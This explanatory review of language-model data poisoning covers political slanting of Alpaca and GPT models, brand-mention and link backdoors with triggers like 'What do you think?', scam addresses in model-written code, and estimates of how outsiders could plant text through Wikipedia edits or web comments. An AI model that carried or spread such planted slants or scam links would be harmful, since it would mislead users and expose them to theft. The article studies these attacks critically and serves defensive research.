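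Yan and colleagues poisoned the training data of Alpaca 7B, an early open assistant with 7 billion weights. Its makers had fine-tuned Meta's Llama model on 52,000 requests paired with answers from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of these examples, or 1%, with requests about the target topic and slanted answers. The same OpenAI model wrote these answers, following an instruction to slant them subtly and only where appropriate. The researchers then removed the instruction from the examples, so Alpaca could learn the slant only from the answers.

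The researchers trained a separate model for each topic and direction, gave each one 200 new requests about its topic, and had ChatGPT classify the answers as positive, neutral or negative. The table compares the clean and poisoned models. It also shows how often the teacher model gave the desired kind of answer when the researchers openly attached the instruction.

| Topic | Negative answers, clean → poisoned | Teacher told to be negative | Positive answers, clean → poisoned | Teacher told to be positive |
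|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | 44.0% | 82.5% → 93.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% → 72.0% | 76.5% | 82.0% → 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% → 32.0% | 34.0% | 35.5% → 73.0% | 83.5% |

Far fewer examples were enough for a large effect. With 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the dataset, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. Using more than 520 examples did not increase the effect. Yan and colleagues suggest that some requests are hard to answer negatively, such as a question about which president Biden served under or a request to list his achievements.

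Poisoning Alpaca's training data slanted its answers about Biden more than directly instructing the model to be negative. When the researchers added that instruction to requests for the unpoisoned model, only 11% of its answers about Biden were negative, probably because such a small model follows instructions poorly. The poisoned examples also had to be about Biden. When the examples instead gave slanted answers to randomly chosen requests, 10.5% of the model's answers about Biden were negative.

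The slant barely spread to related topics. The researchers tested nine control topics for each target. After the attack on Biden, negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. After the attack on abortion, negative answers about euthanasia rose by 2.9 points, while those about gun control fell slightly. The largest spillover was 5.3 points, from OpenAI to its competitor DeepMind. A tester who checked the model's general political leanings could easily miss a slant this narrow.

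The slanted answers were lower in quality, though, according to GPT-4, which rated answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the hidden instruction. The poisoned models scored about the same as the clean one on general requests, but the score fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on Biden and from 7.0 to 4.4 on OpenAI. The teacher's score fell by a similar amount when it was told to be negative about Biden, so the bias itself probably lowered the ratings, rather than damage from the poisoning. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and thought people would struggle to spot the bias without looking things up, but they did not test this on users.

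### Why did abortion move least?

Negative answers about abortion rose by 22 points, compared with 44.5 for Biden and 66 for OpenAI. Yan and colleagues guess that pretraining explains the difference. People have argued about abortion for decades, so Llama's pretraining data contained a lot of text about it, and the model may have already learned a stable way of discussing it. OpenAI was a much newer subject. If they are right, the topics people argue about most would be the hardest to poison.

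Their own results point to another explanation. The teacher wrote the poisoned answers, and even when explicitly told to be negative, it was negative on only 34% of the test requests about abortion. If its rate was similar on the training requests, about two thirds of the poisoned examples were not clearly negative, and the poisoned model's 32% nearly matched the rate in its poisoned data. Pretraining may still explain why the teacher wasn't negative more often, but so might OpenAI's post-training or the instruction to be subtle.

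The attacks in the positive direction also count against the idea that abortion is unusually resistant. Positive answers about abortion rose by 37.5 percentage points, more than for either of the other topics. Biden and OpenAI had less room to rise because more than 80% of the clean model's answers about them were already positive. The attack achieved 58% of the possible increase for abortion, 60% for Biden and 83% for OpenAI. Abortion was about as easy to steer as Biden in the positive direction but much harder in the negative direction. A better test of the pretraining explanation would use equally hostile examples for several topics and compare how often each topic occurs in the pretraining data.

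These percentages also measure tone, which is only loosely related to a political position. An answer that dwells on medical complications might count as negative about abortion without opposing legal access to it. Yan and colleagues showed that 520 examples can change how a small assistant talks about abortion, but they did not test whether the model would recommend an organisation, such as a crisis pregnancy center.

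Mild poisoned examples are harder to filter out. In the negative attack, answers about abortion lost only one point of quality, and a quality filter tested as a defence missed more of the poisoned examples about abortion than of the harsher ones about Biden.

### How honest examples weaken the slant

Alpaca's original dataset contained only seven requests that mentioned Biden, so when the attacker added 520 poisoned examples, they made up almost all of the fine-tuning data about him. To test how clean examples about Biden would affect the attack, Yan and colleagues added some while keeping the poisoned examples at 0.5% of the dataset, or about 260.

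Without added clean examples, 44.5% of the answers about Biden were negative. Adding as many clean examples as poisoned ones reduced this to 21.5%, and adding twice as many reduced it to 13%. The researchers saw the same pattern with a different payload, a harmless line of code that the model was supposed to insert into Python programs. It appeared in 29.3% of programs when the dataset had no clean Python examples and in 1.2% when clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones two to one.

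This is direct evidence that clean data about a topic weakens a backdoor on that topic. The effect fell by about 70% while the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, so in this setting the count alone does not determine the attack's success. The result supports the dilution argument for common keywords, at least in fine-tuning.

The implications for pretraining are less clear. Even in the most diluted run, the attacker had written a third of the examples about Biden, whereas 250 planted pages about a common keyword might make up only a thousandth of the pages that mention it. If the effect kept shrinking with dilution, little of it would remain at that level. But the clean examples in this experiment were the kind best able to counteract the planted ones because, unlike most web pages, they answered the same kinds of request in the same format.

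Developers can add clean examples about popular programming languages as a remedy, but Yan and colleagues point out that nobody can cover every controversial subject in advance. An attacker could choose a local candidate or a new ballot measure that the developer never thought of.

### Models that judge text about a politician

A poisoned model can also have political effects when it analyzes what other people write. Companies use language models to sort comments, detect threats and measure public opinion. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, studied how a poisoned model handles such tasks when the text mentions a chosen name. They illustrated the danger with "Joe Biden", but the trigger in most of their tests was "James Bond".

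Researchers fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, five for judging sentiment and five for detecting abusive language. They added a total of 100 poisoned examples to half of these datasets to link a chosen name with positive verdicts. They then tested the models on 13 tasks not used in training, inserting the name into negative statements. When the poisoned examples were hostile statements mislabelled as positive, a model with 3 billion weights called 92.8% of the test statements positive. Accuracy on ordinary text did not fall.

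Poisoned examples with correct labels were less effective but still worked. When every poisoned example was a truly positive statement with a positive label, the error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. A human reviewer who checks the labels would find nothing wrong, because the slant comes from selecting only positive statements.

A campaign could poison such a model to make public opinion of its candidate look better than it was, or to let abuse of an opponent through a filter. Neither attack would require anyone to read persuasive text from a chatbot.

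Wan and colleagues also used poisoned data to make models fail on text containing a trigger name. They poisoned a wider range of tasks in these tests, and the models typically responded to such text with one or two meaningless characters. An attacker could use this to keep a chatbot from summarising or translating news about an opponent. Users would notice the failure at once, though many might mistake it for an ordinary fault.

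### Does a larger model resist?

The models in these experiments were much smaller than today's commercial ones, so it matters whether larger models are easier or harder to poison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a slightly weaker slant in the larger of two summarisers. Wan and colleagues found that size had opposite effects on their two attacks. The error rate on judging tasks more than doubled from the model with 770 million weights to the one with 3 billion, but the largest model, with 11 billion, was the most resistant to the attack that produced meaningless output.

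Larger models were usually more vulnerable to attacks that slant political answers. Yan and colleagues repeated their negative attacks on Alpaca models with up to 65 billion weights. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives the share of negative answers from the clean and poisoned models.

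| Weights | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.5% → 33.0% | 3.0% → 61.0% | 12.5% → 16.0% |
| 13 billion | 1.5% → 35.5% | 4.5% → 56.5% | 14.0% → 16.5% |
| 30 billion | 1.0% → 39.0% | 5.0% → 65.5% | 11.5% → 21.0% |
| 65 billion | 0.5% → 40.5% | 5.5% → 72.5% | 15.5% → 28.0% |

The abortion column changes most across the models. The attack had almost no effect on the two smaller models, and with about 200 test requests, a gap of three points could easily be chance. In the largest model the gap was 12.5 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Larger models may be better at learning a mild and inconsistent pattern from the same examples. If so, the risk for larger models is greater than the small effect on abortion in the 7-billion-weight model suggests.

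Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They imagined a careless company, rather than an attacker, that wants to fine-tune a model to edit news but whose articles happen to lean one way. To imitate this, they had a chatbot write questions about Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They mixed 25 to 100 of these answers with passages from books to make datasets of 5,000 examples, for poisoning rates of 0.5% to 2%. They then asked the models 50 new questions about Biden and scored the bias in the answers from 0 to 1.

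After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more bias on average. The researchers estimated by regression that a model ten times as large gained about 0.09 more on the bias scale. If size made no difference, a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time. After one pass, the trend was weaker and could easily have been due to chance.

Google's Gemma 2 family clearly showed the opposite trend, with less bias in its larger models. Its smallest model was unusually easy to poison, so the larger ones may not be unusually robust. In a longer version of the paper, Bowen and colleagues suggest that the cause could be distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The overall trend is clearer without Gemma 2, but excluding the one family that doesn't fit would be hard to justify without knowing why it differs.

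The increase with model size is also modest. The regression implies a difference of about 0.15 on the scale between models with 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights, and some model families differed from each other by more than that. Still, these results give no reason to expect that larger models will be safe from political poisoning.

Commercial models were vulnerable too. Yan and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, and the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0.5% to 29%. Bowen and colleagues used the same service on four models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score, and GPT-3.5 also learned a significant bias. OpenAI's automatic checks blocked the fourth, GPT-4o mini, after fine-tuning.

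### What the attackers controlled

In all of these attacks on assistants, the researchers chose how many slanted examples went into the fine-tuning data and knew that training would use every one. An outsider would have to either work for a company that writes training examples or get a developer to adopt a poisoned dataset. Yan and colleagues describe getting this access as a significant obstacle. The GPT results do not remove that obstacle, because fine-tuning through OpenAI's service changes only the customer's own copy of the model, not the public ChatGPT.

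The poisoning rates were also high. Bowen and colleagues tested rates of 0.5% and above, but they warn that the share of planted text in a real training set could be orders of magnitude lower. Their clean data consisted of book passages, which probably contained little or nothing about Biden, so the models saw almost no other text about him to offset the slanted answers. The near-maximum scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence of how an attack would fare on a topic that the rest of the dataset covers well.

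Most of the models attacked in these experiments are now outdated. Alpaca dates from early 2023 and had no preference training, and the 2021 summarisation models were hundreds of times smaller than the largest models Bowen and colleagues tested. GPT-4o, the newest commercial model in these experiments, is two years old. There has also been little research on slanting a model's answers on a whole subject. A systematic literature search by Fendley and colleagues found only four papers on poisoning a concept through instruction tuning.

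Later research uses newer models and disguises the poisoning more carefully. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) again uses Alpaca's 52,000 examples, but poisons them to make a model favour a target such as the United Kingdom while also teaching it to write concisely. A developer who wanted short answers would get them, and so have less reason to suspect the data. The examples can look unrelated to politics. One pro-UK dataset, made with Google's Gemma 3, includes a request to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The researchers also tried versions in which the preference was meant to appear only after a trigger word. They are concerned about "secret loyalties", where a model covertly serves someone's interests.

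A test that poisons pretraining data instead is closer to what someone with a website could do. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch on corpora containing controlled amounts of text that favoured one of two competing entities. They then instruction-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples, which could have weakened the preference.

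The planted text came in three formats: conversations between a user and an assistant, questions with labelled answers, and plain text without labels. Plain text is the most relevant to propaganda because few web pages look like chatbot transcripts, and a developer could search for the ones that do.

The researchers measured the slant by comparing the probabilities a model gave to two completions that differed only in the entity's name. This is much more sensitive than counting slanted answers. If poisoning raised the probability of the favoured name from one in a million to three in a million, the model would go from neutral to biased on this test, but users would almost never see the name.

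## Can planted data make a model recommend a brand or a scam link?

Researchers have made models mention a chosen brand, and in one case a chosen link, by poisoning post-training data. Brand mentions are easier to measure than political slant because an answer either contains the name or doesn't. The main experiments made models mention the brand either in answers on every subject or in response to an unrelated phrase. Neither design quite matches an attack that promotes a scam when users mention crypto.

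### A burger chain in answers about everything

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, tried to make a model promote McDonald's. They took 52,000 requests and answers from GPT-4 and replaced 1% to 10% of the answers (520 to 5,200) with ones that mentioned the chain. They had a chatbot write the planted answers, as Yan and colleagues did in their Biden experiment, and called the method AutoPoison.

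The requests covered many subjects, and the poison had no trigger because the aim was for the brand to appear whatever the user asked. At least 90% of the answers in the dataset were honest, and each of these trained the model to respond without promoting the brand.

The team fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, an older family of open models from Meta, and tested them on human-written requests from a different dataset. It measured the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's. This share rose with the poisoning rate and was higher in larger models, the largest of which had 6.7 billion weights. At poisoning rates up to 5%, Llama 2 was less affected than OPT and the original Llama at about the same size.

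Shu and colleagues did not score the tone of the mentions, which varies in their examples. When a user wanted ideas for a dinner party, the model proposed a McDonald's theme. When another asked for an unpopular opinion, it said McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. It also put McDonald's first in a list of famous Swedish companies. A paying advertiser would want the model to recommend the restaurants, but it had only learned to mention the name.

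The researchers found no loss of general ability, but their tests could hardly have detected one because the clean model was already so weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the clean and poisoned models both scored about 25.4%, about what guessing would give. When GPT-4 graded their conversations out of 10, the clean model averaged 2.0 and the poisoned one 2.1.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes a later attack with the same payload. Researchers built models that behaved normally until someone quantized them, which means rounding the weights to save memory. McDonald's then appeared in up to 74.7% of answers, compared with almost none before. This was model poisoning, though, because the attackers controlled the training.

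### Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead poisoned the preference training of 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They used a public Anthropic dataset that pairs each request with a better and a worse answer. They ran separate attacks for Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration, each time having a chatbot lightly rewrite the better answer in 3% of the examples to mention the target.

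They also added "What do you think?" to the end of each poisoned request as the trigger. Unlike a rare string, this is a sentence people type unprompted, but it isn't tied to a topic. The attack was meant to bring up Tesla whether the user asked about cars or dishwashers.

Fu and colleagues measured success as the share of triggered answers that mentioned the target, minus the share in a clean model's answers. The table gives this difference in percentage points for some of the models, and the median across all 22.

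| Model | Tesla | Starbucks | Trump | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 25.2 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 86.1 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 22.5 | 47.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 97.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66.5 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 18.5 |
| Median of all 22 | 4.0 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 31.6 |

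The effect varied widely between models. The same poisoned data made one model mention Starbucks in nearly every triggered answer but had almost no effect on another. Even the closely related Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 differed by 63 points on immigration. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs. Fu and colleagues suspect that the effect also depends on how often a clean model mentions the target. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones in some model families and less vulnerable in others.

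Without the trigger, mentions usually stayed within two points of the clean model's level. The clearest exception was Llama-2-13B, where the Starbucks attack shifted mentions by 16 points.

The experiment did not measure tone, so an answer that attacked Trump counted the same as one that praised him. Fu and colleagues also found that the payload could make answers less helpful. They had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' answers with the better answers in the original dataset. It rated the clean Qwen-1.5-14B's answers as more helpful 58% of the time, but only 26% of the time after the model learned to mention Trump. Users would probably find a chatbot that keeps changing the subject annoying, but they may not suspect poisoning.

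### Why did "please" make such a poor trigger?

In a smaller test, Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla attack with other triggers on two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-1.5-14B. The attack had success rates of 96.6% and 99.4% with the out-of-place word "SUDO", a computer command, but only 6.7% and 3.4% with the everyday word "please".

The researchers attribute the difference to triggers working better when they clash with the text around them. Dilution could also explain it. People write "please" in all kinds of requests, so the clean data probably included many examples in which the word had nothing to do with Tesla. However, "think" is also a common word and still reached 56.8% and 87.7%, perhaps because people rarely end a request with it. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately, but either one would make "crypto" a harder trigger for a scammer to use.

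Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of f, the share of answers mentioning the target, rose roughly in a straight line with the poisoning rate r. For Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B, their fitted formula was:

log f = 153.99r − 7.36

The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially, but its formula suggests otherwise. If the logarithm is natural, a poisoning rate of 1% multiplies f by about 4.7, while a rate of 0.1% multiplies it by only 1.17, so a model that almost never mentions Tesla would still almost never mention it.

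### Praise is easier to plant than criticism

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured tone, which matters to advertisers and campaigners. They poisoned preference data to make models mention a target either favourably or unfavourably, then trained the models in several rounds. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a request, a second model that had been trained on the poisoned data picked the best one, and the first model learned from it.

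On the Anthropic dataset, after three rounds, each of the six favourable attacks made at least 99.5% of answers mention the target in a positive tone. The unfavourable attacks were much less reliable, reaching 55.7% for Antifa and 52.2% for Shell, but only 1.9% for refugees and 0.6% for Pfizer. Yan and colleagues had also found abortion easier to steer in the positive direction. This may be because the clean examples in such datasets reward a friendly tone, which would make praise easier to plant than criticism.

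Even praise did not always take hold. On a second dataset, the favourable attack for Coca-Cola reached only 6.1% after three rounds.

When the poison was in the preference data itself, favourable mentions of Antifa rose from 9.2% before the first round to 53.1%, 97.2% and finally 100%. The model that chooses the best answer has learned to pick answers that contain the payload, so each round makes the payload more common. Post-training can weaken poison from web pages only if its own data is clean.

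### Why a link is harder to plant than an opinion

A slant can still work after almost any change of wording, such as calling a politician "unreliable" instead of "untrustworthy". But a scam link has to be exact, because one wrong character in the domain name sends the user to another site or to none.

The probability that a model reproduces a link correctly is the product of the probabilities of the link's tokens. If a link has 12 tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 95%, it gets the whole link right 54% of the time. At 80% per token, that falls to 7%. A slant can be expressed in many ways, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the suitable wordings.

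Models can memorise exact strings, though, and Shu and colleagues got one to memorise a link. They replaced McDonald's with the address of a YouTube video and poisoned 5% of the data, or 2,600 examples. A model with only 1.3 billion weights then reproduced the address exactly in many of its answers. It presented the link as a recipe, an album or a guide to a first date in San Francisco, and gave it to a user who asked where to find out what was on the ballot in Wisconsin.

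That address was probably easy to learn. It leads to Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", which people have posted as a prank for years, so the model may have seen the address many times in pretraining. A scammer's new domain would lack that advantage. But the most successful payload in these tests was a fictional brand, so an unfamiliar name may not be much of an obstacle.

This attack had no trigger either. Yan and colleagues came closer to what a scammer needs when they made a model insert a fixed line of code into Python programs, because the model produced an exact string on a particular topic. But both experiments poisoned instruction data rather than web pages.

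A link is also easier to stop than an opinion once the model has written it. A chatbot's operator can check every address against a list of known scam sites before the user sees it, but no comparable list exists for opinions about abortion. The scam site must also still be online when the user clicks. A brand name falls between the two. It is a fixed string like a link, but readers will understand a misspelling, and an operator would not block a legitimate brand such as McDonald's as a scam.

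### The Solana wallet, revisited

Deployed chatbots have produced scam links, but cases clearly caused by poisoned training data are hard to find. The most cited case is the trading-bot theft of November 2024. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the conversation from the log the victim published.

He wanted a program that would buy tokens on Pump.fun, a legitimate trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Pump.fun had no official interface that let other people's programs place orders, but scammers had set up a fake one, with documentation that closely matched what he asked for. ChatGPT's first scripts were harmless, but once he named the platform, it wrote code that sent his private key to the scammers. He fixed errors in the code with ChatGPT's help over several rounds. Within 30 minutes of his running it, the scammers had emptied his wallet.

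The dates support CryptoSlate's suspicion that ChatGPT found the address through a web search. Azuma (2024), in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, thought the model had probably learned it from contaminated training data. But Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of the training data for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, and the scammers registered their domain about 11 months later. Unless ChatGPT was using a model with newer data, it must have found the site while answering.

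*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, by the security company Netcraft, describes a campaign that deliberately promoted the fake interface through tutorials, forum posts and dozens of code repositories, some under elaborate false identities. Netcraft believes the scammers designed the accounts to get into AI training data. That may be right, but the same material would also attract search engines and human programmers, so we can't tell from the material alone which of these the scammers were targeting.

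At least five programmers copied the malicious code into their own public projects, according to Netcraft. Those copies could end up in future training data. Netcraft does not show that any model has learned the address this way.

### Scam addresses in model-written code

To find out whether the theft was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues checked four commercial and open models for scam addresses, with web search excluded. They collected the text of 28,570 known scam pages and used language models to turn it into programming requests. They gave more than 265,000 of these requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. Three security services checked every address in the resulting programs. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained at least one address that a service flagged as malicious.

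The researchers designed each request to lead a model towards a particular scam page, so the results don't measure the risk programmers face in ordinary use. All four models wrote malicious code for 3,150 requests, and 1,991 of those requests contained a known scam address or domain. In those cases, a model could have copied the address or domain from the request rather than learned it in training.

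The requests that named no scam site are better evidence. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,035 of them and tested seven models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote malicious addresses for 14% of the requests, GPT-5 for 21% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 49%. These rates are high partly because the benchmark, which the researchers call a stress test, includes only requests that all four older models had already failed. Gemini's rate is low in large part because it refused to write code for many of the requests. The addresses must still have come from the models' weights, since neither the requests nor a web search supplied them.

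How the malicious domains got into the models' output is less certain. Chen and colleagues argue that the training data included scam pages collected along with the rest of the web. They note that all four original models produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, which suggests a common source. But the four models had received the same requests, many of which named a domain, so some overlap was inevitable.

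Models may also have made up some of the addresses. The benchmark requests without a scam site led to 1,853 malicious domains, of which 1,105 were missing from the researchers' starting databases. Some were real scams that the databases had missed. MetaMask, a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, confirmed 62 domains that the team reported from the whole project. Many of the other new addresses were dead by the time the researchers checked them. In some cases, a scammer may have taken over a once honest site whose address the model had learned from legitimate pages.

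Most of the known scam addresses were most plausibly collected by accident. Scammers publish pages to catch people, and web crawlers copy them. The audit planted nothing and found no sign that anyone had written those pages to change a model. It is still probably the best indirect evidence for the Lemmy commenter's worry, because it suggests that ordinary web text can leave scam addresses in a commercial model and that post-training doesn't reliably remove them. The effect was strongest for narrow requests that closely matched a scam page, where there may be few honest pages competing with it. A general question about where to keep Bitcoin is much harder to target.

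Standard safety filters helped little. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of about 3,450 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%, presumably because a scam address looks much like any other. When the researchers told GPT-4o to search the web and check each address, the share of programs containing malicious addresses fell from 50% to 29%. They recommend that products automatically check addresses against scam databases, which they believed no major model did at the time. Such checks would have caught every case they counted, but only because they used the same kind of service to identify those cases.

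### Addresses that nobody planted

In 2025 Netcraft also asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using questions that someone who had lost a bookmark might type. The answers contained 97 different domains, none of which was a live scam site. Sixty-four belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing, concluded that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. *Phishing Scams Can Deceive Large Language Models* (Alger, 2025) similarly reported worrying results "one-third of the time". The published figures don't support either statement, because they count each domain once, however many answers it appeared in. If a model gave a bank's real address 99 times and a wrong one once, that would count as one right domain and one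 wrong one.

The model probably made up most of the wrong addresses, since a scammer has little reason to plant text promoting a domain that nobody has registered. Netcraft also found that the model did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global brands, which would make sense if its training data contained little about the smaller institutions and it was guessing. An invented address can still become dangerous if a scammer later registers it, which requires no poisoning.

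Netcraft saw one real phishing link. When a user asked for the Wells Fargo login page, Perplexity put a convincing fake above the bank's own site. Perplexity searches the web for its answers, so the fake link probably came from its search results.

### From a crypto question to a working scam link

No published experiment appears to have used pretraining data alone to make a model reliably produce a working scam link in response to a common topic word. Hu and colleagues came closest with their download command, but the trigger was an unusual file path. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* covers preferences between competing names, which is closer to a brand recommendation than to a scam link.

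A scammer who could only publish web pages would have to overcome competition from honest recommendations, the need for an exact string and the developer's post-training. Shu and colleagues avoided the competition and the post-training by poisoning instruction data and not tying the attack to a topic. Chen and colleagues found accidental scam addresses that got past all three obstacles, but only for requests chosen to bring them out, and nobody knows how many scam pages that took.

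## Could planted text reach a commercial model and survive its later training?

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned text into the training data themselves. A real scammer or campaigner would have to get it into a developer's training data, and its effect would have to survive the rest of the training.

An outsider could try planting text on the public web, poisoning instruction or preference data that a developer gets from someone else, or altering an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and passing it on.

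### What access does each route need?

Anyone can publish on the web, so this route suits the crypto scammer best. But the attacker can't control which pages the developer collects or discards, or how it trains the model later. Commercial developers rarely publish those decisions.

Poisoned instruction or preference data affects a model more per example than poisoned web text, as the attacks on answers about Biden showed, but the attacker must work at a data supplier or get developers to adopt a poisoned dataset. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, consider poisoning this data less practical than poisoning web text, because commercial developers curate their post-training data heavily and often check it by hand.

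Researchers often use public datasets instead. Zhang and colleagues used two in their experiments, one of which contained some unsafe answers marked as the better ones. They removed these with an automatic safety classifier, which presumably would not have flagged an answer recommending a particular crypto wallet.

An attacker can distribute a tampered model by training an existing open-weight model further and publishing the result. This kind of model poisoning requires some computing power and people who trust the model enough to download it, but no access to anyone else's data.

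A modest amount of extra training can shift a model's politics. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues continued pretraining an open Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights on news text coordinated by the Chinese state. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes similar training that planted false beliefs in models with 3 and 7 billion weights. The beliefs carried over to new question formats and, more weakly, to other languages. After longer training, the models kept giving the false answers but could no longer justify them coherently, which might alert a user.

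A tampered model affects only the people who download it or use a product built on it. It doesn't change ChatGPT or Claude unless their developers train them on its answers. An outsider who wants to influence a large commercial model therefore depends mostly on planting text on the web.

### Expired domains and copies of Wikipedia

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that outsiders could poison large web datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten popular datasets, most of them collections of captioned images. The publisher of such a dataset gives out a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from them. If a domain expires, someone else can buy it and put different images at the same addresses.

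The researchers estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 700 million images, for $60. They bought a few domains to count the downloads but served no images from them. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in a private copy of LAION-400M. 60% of the time, this changed how the trained model classified a chosen image.

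The same team also studied Wikipedia, which matters more for language models. Developers train on periodic copies of it. Volunteers reverse a lot of vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is still there when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy. The team estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles. The researchers changed no articles and based the estimate on the timing of past edits and reversals. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure.

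Two checks found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. In one dataset, a single domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, no domain fitted. Both checks covered only images, and neither is recent. Six image datasets now come with a digital fingerprint of each image, so users can detect replacements.

The effect of poisoning Wikipedia depends on its share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues put that share at 4.3% for OLMo, an open model, and concluded that Wikipedia edits alone could poison up to 0.27% of the training data. In Dolma 3, a newer collection for the same family of models, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents. If an attacker could alter 6.5% of those, about 0.004% of all documents would be poisoned. The two estimates measure Wikipedia's share differently, so they are only roughly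 comparable, but they suggest that the wider web is now a much bigger target.

### From a public comment to a training corpus

Many websites publish text from strangers in the form of comments. Graf and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text planted in comments would end up in a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

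P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text captured) × P(page not filtered out)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first probability, the researchers looked at 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the existing comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers of about 38 words, and posted nothing on real websites. The software that turns a web page into plain text kept the planted words 71.9% of the time.

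They then applied the filters that Dolma 3's developers had used. Basic rules, such as those on length and repetition, let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed a filter for English text, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality filter. Together, these steps kept 5.5% of the pages.

The filters discarded most of the pages, but largely for reasons unrelated to the poison. With their original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages survived, and the researchers did not consider the difference from the poisoned versions significant. A filter that evaluates a whole page will have trouble detecting 38 planted words in it.

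At a probability of 0.13% per page, an attacker who wanted 250 planted documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 of those would have comments, so the attacker could do nothing on most of the pages and would post far fewer than 190,000 comments. The planted text would survive extraction on about 4,600 pages, and about 250 of those would pass the filters.

The first probability is likely too high, though, because it assumes an attacker could post on every page that shows comments. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the overall probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the search would cover about 820,000 pages. The estimate also leaves out the chance that spam filters or moderators delete a comment before a crawler copies it.

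The target of 250 surviving comments is also doubtful. It comes from the gibberish experiment, in which the planted documents averaged about 1,700 tokens. A 38-word comment has about 50, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much planted text. Matching the full amount would require about 8,400 surviving comments, which would mean attempts on more than six million pages. No one has shown that even this amount would plant a scam link.

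Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents. The comparison fairly illustrates how much of the web strangers can add text to, but Wikipedia's share is of the finished corpus, while the 0.13% is of crawled pages before filtering. An attacker would also have to comment on every page that allows it to reach 0.13%. Still, Wikipedia is one site whose volunteers watch for vandalism, while comments are scattered over a vast number of sites with no shared supervision.

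### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues also tested whether buying advertisements could put planted text on thousands of other people's pages. They found that the words of an advertisement almost never reach the crawler.

A web page usually arrives with an empty space for each advertisement, which a script then fills. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts, so it saves the empty space. Of more than a million advertising slots in its archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

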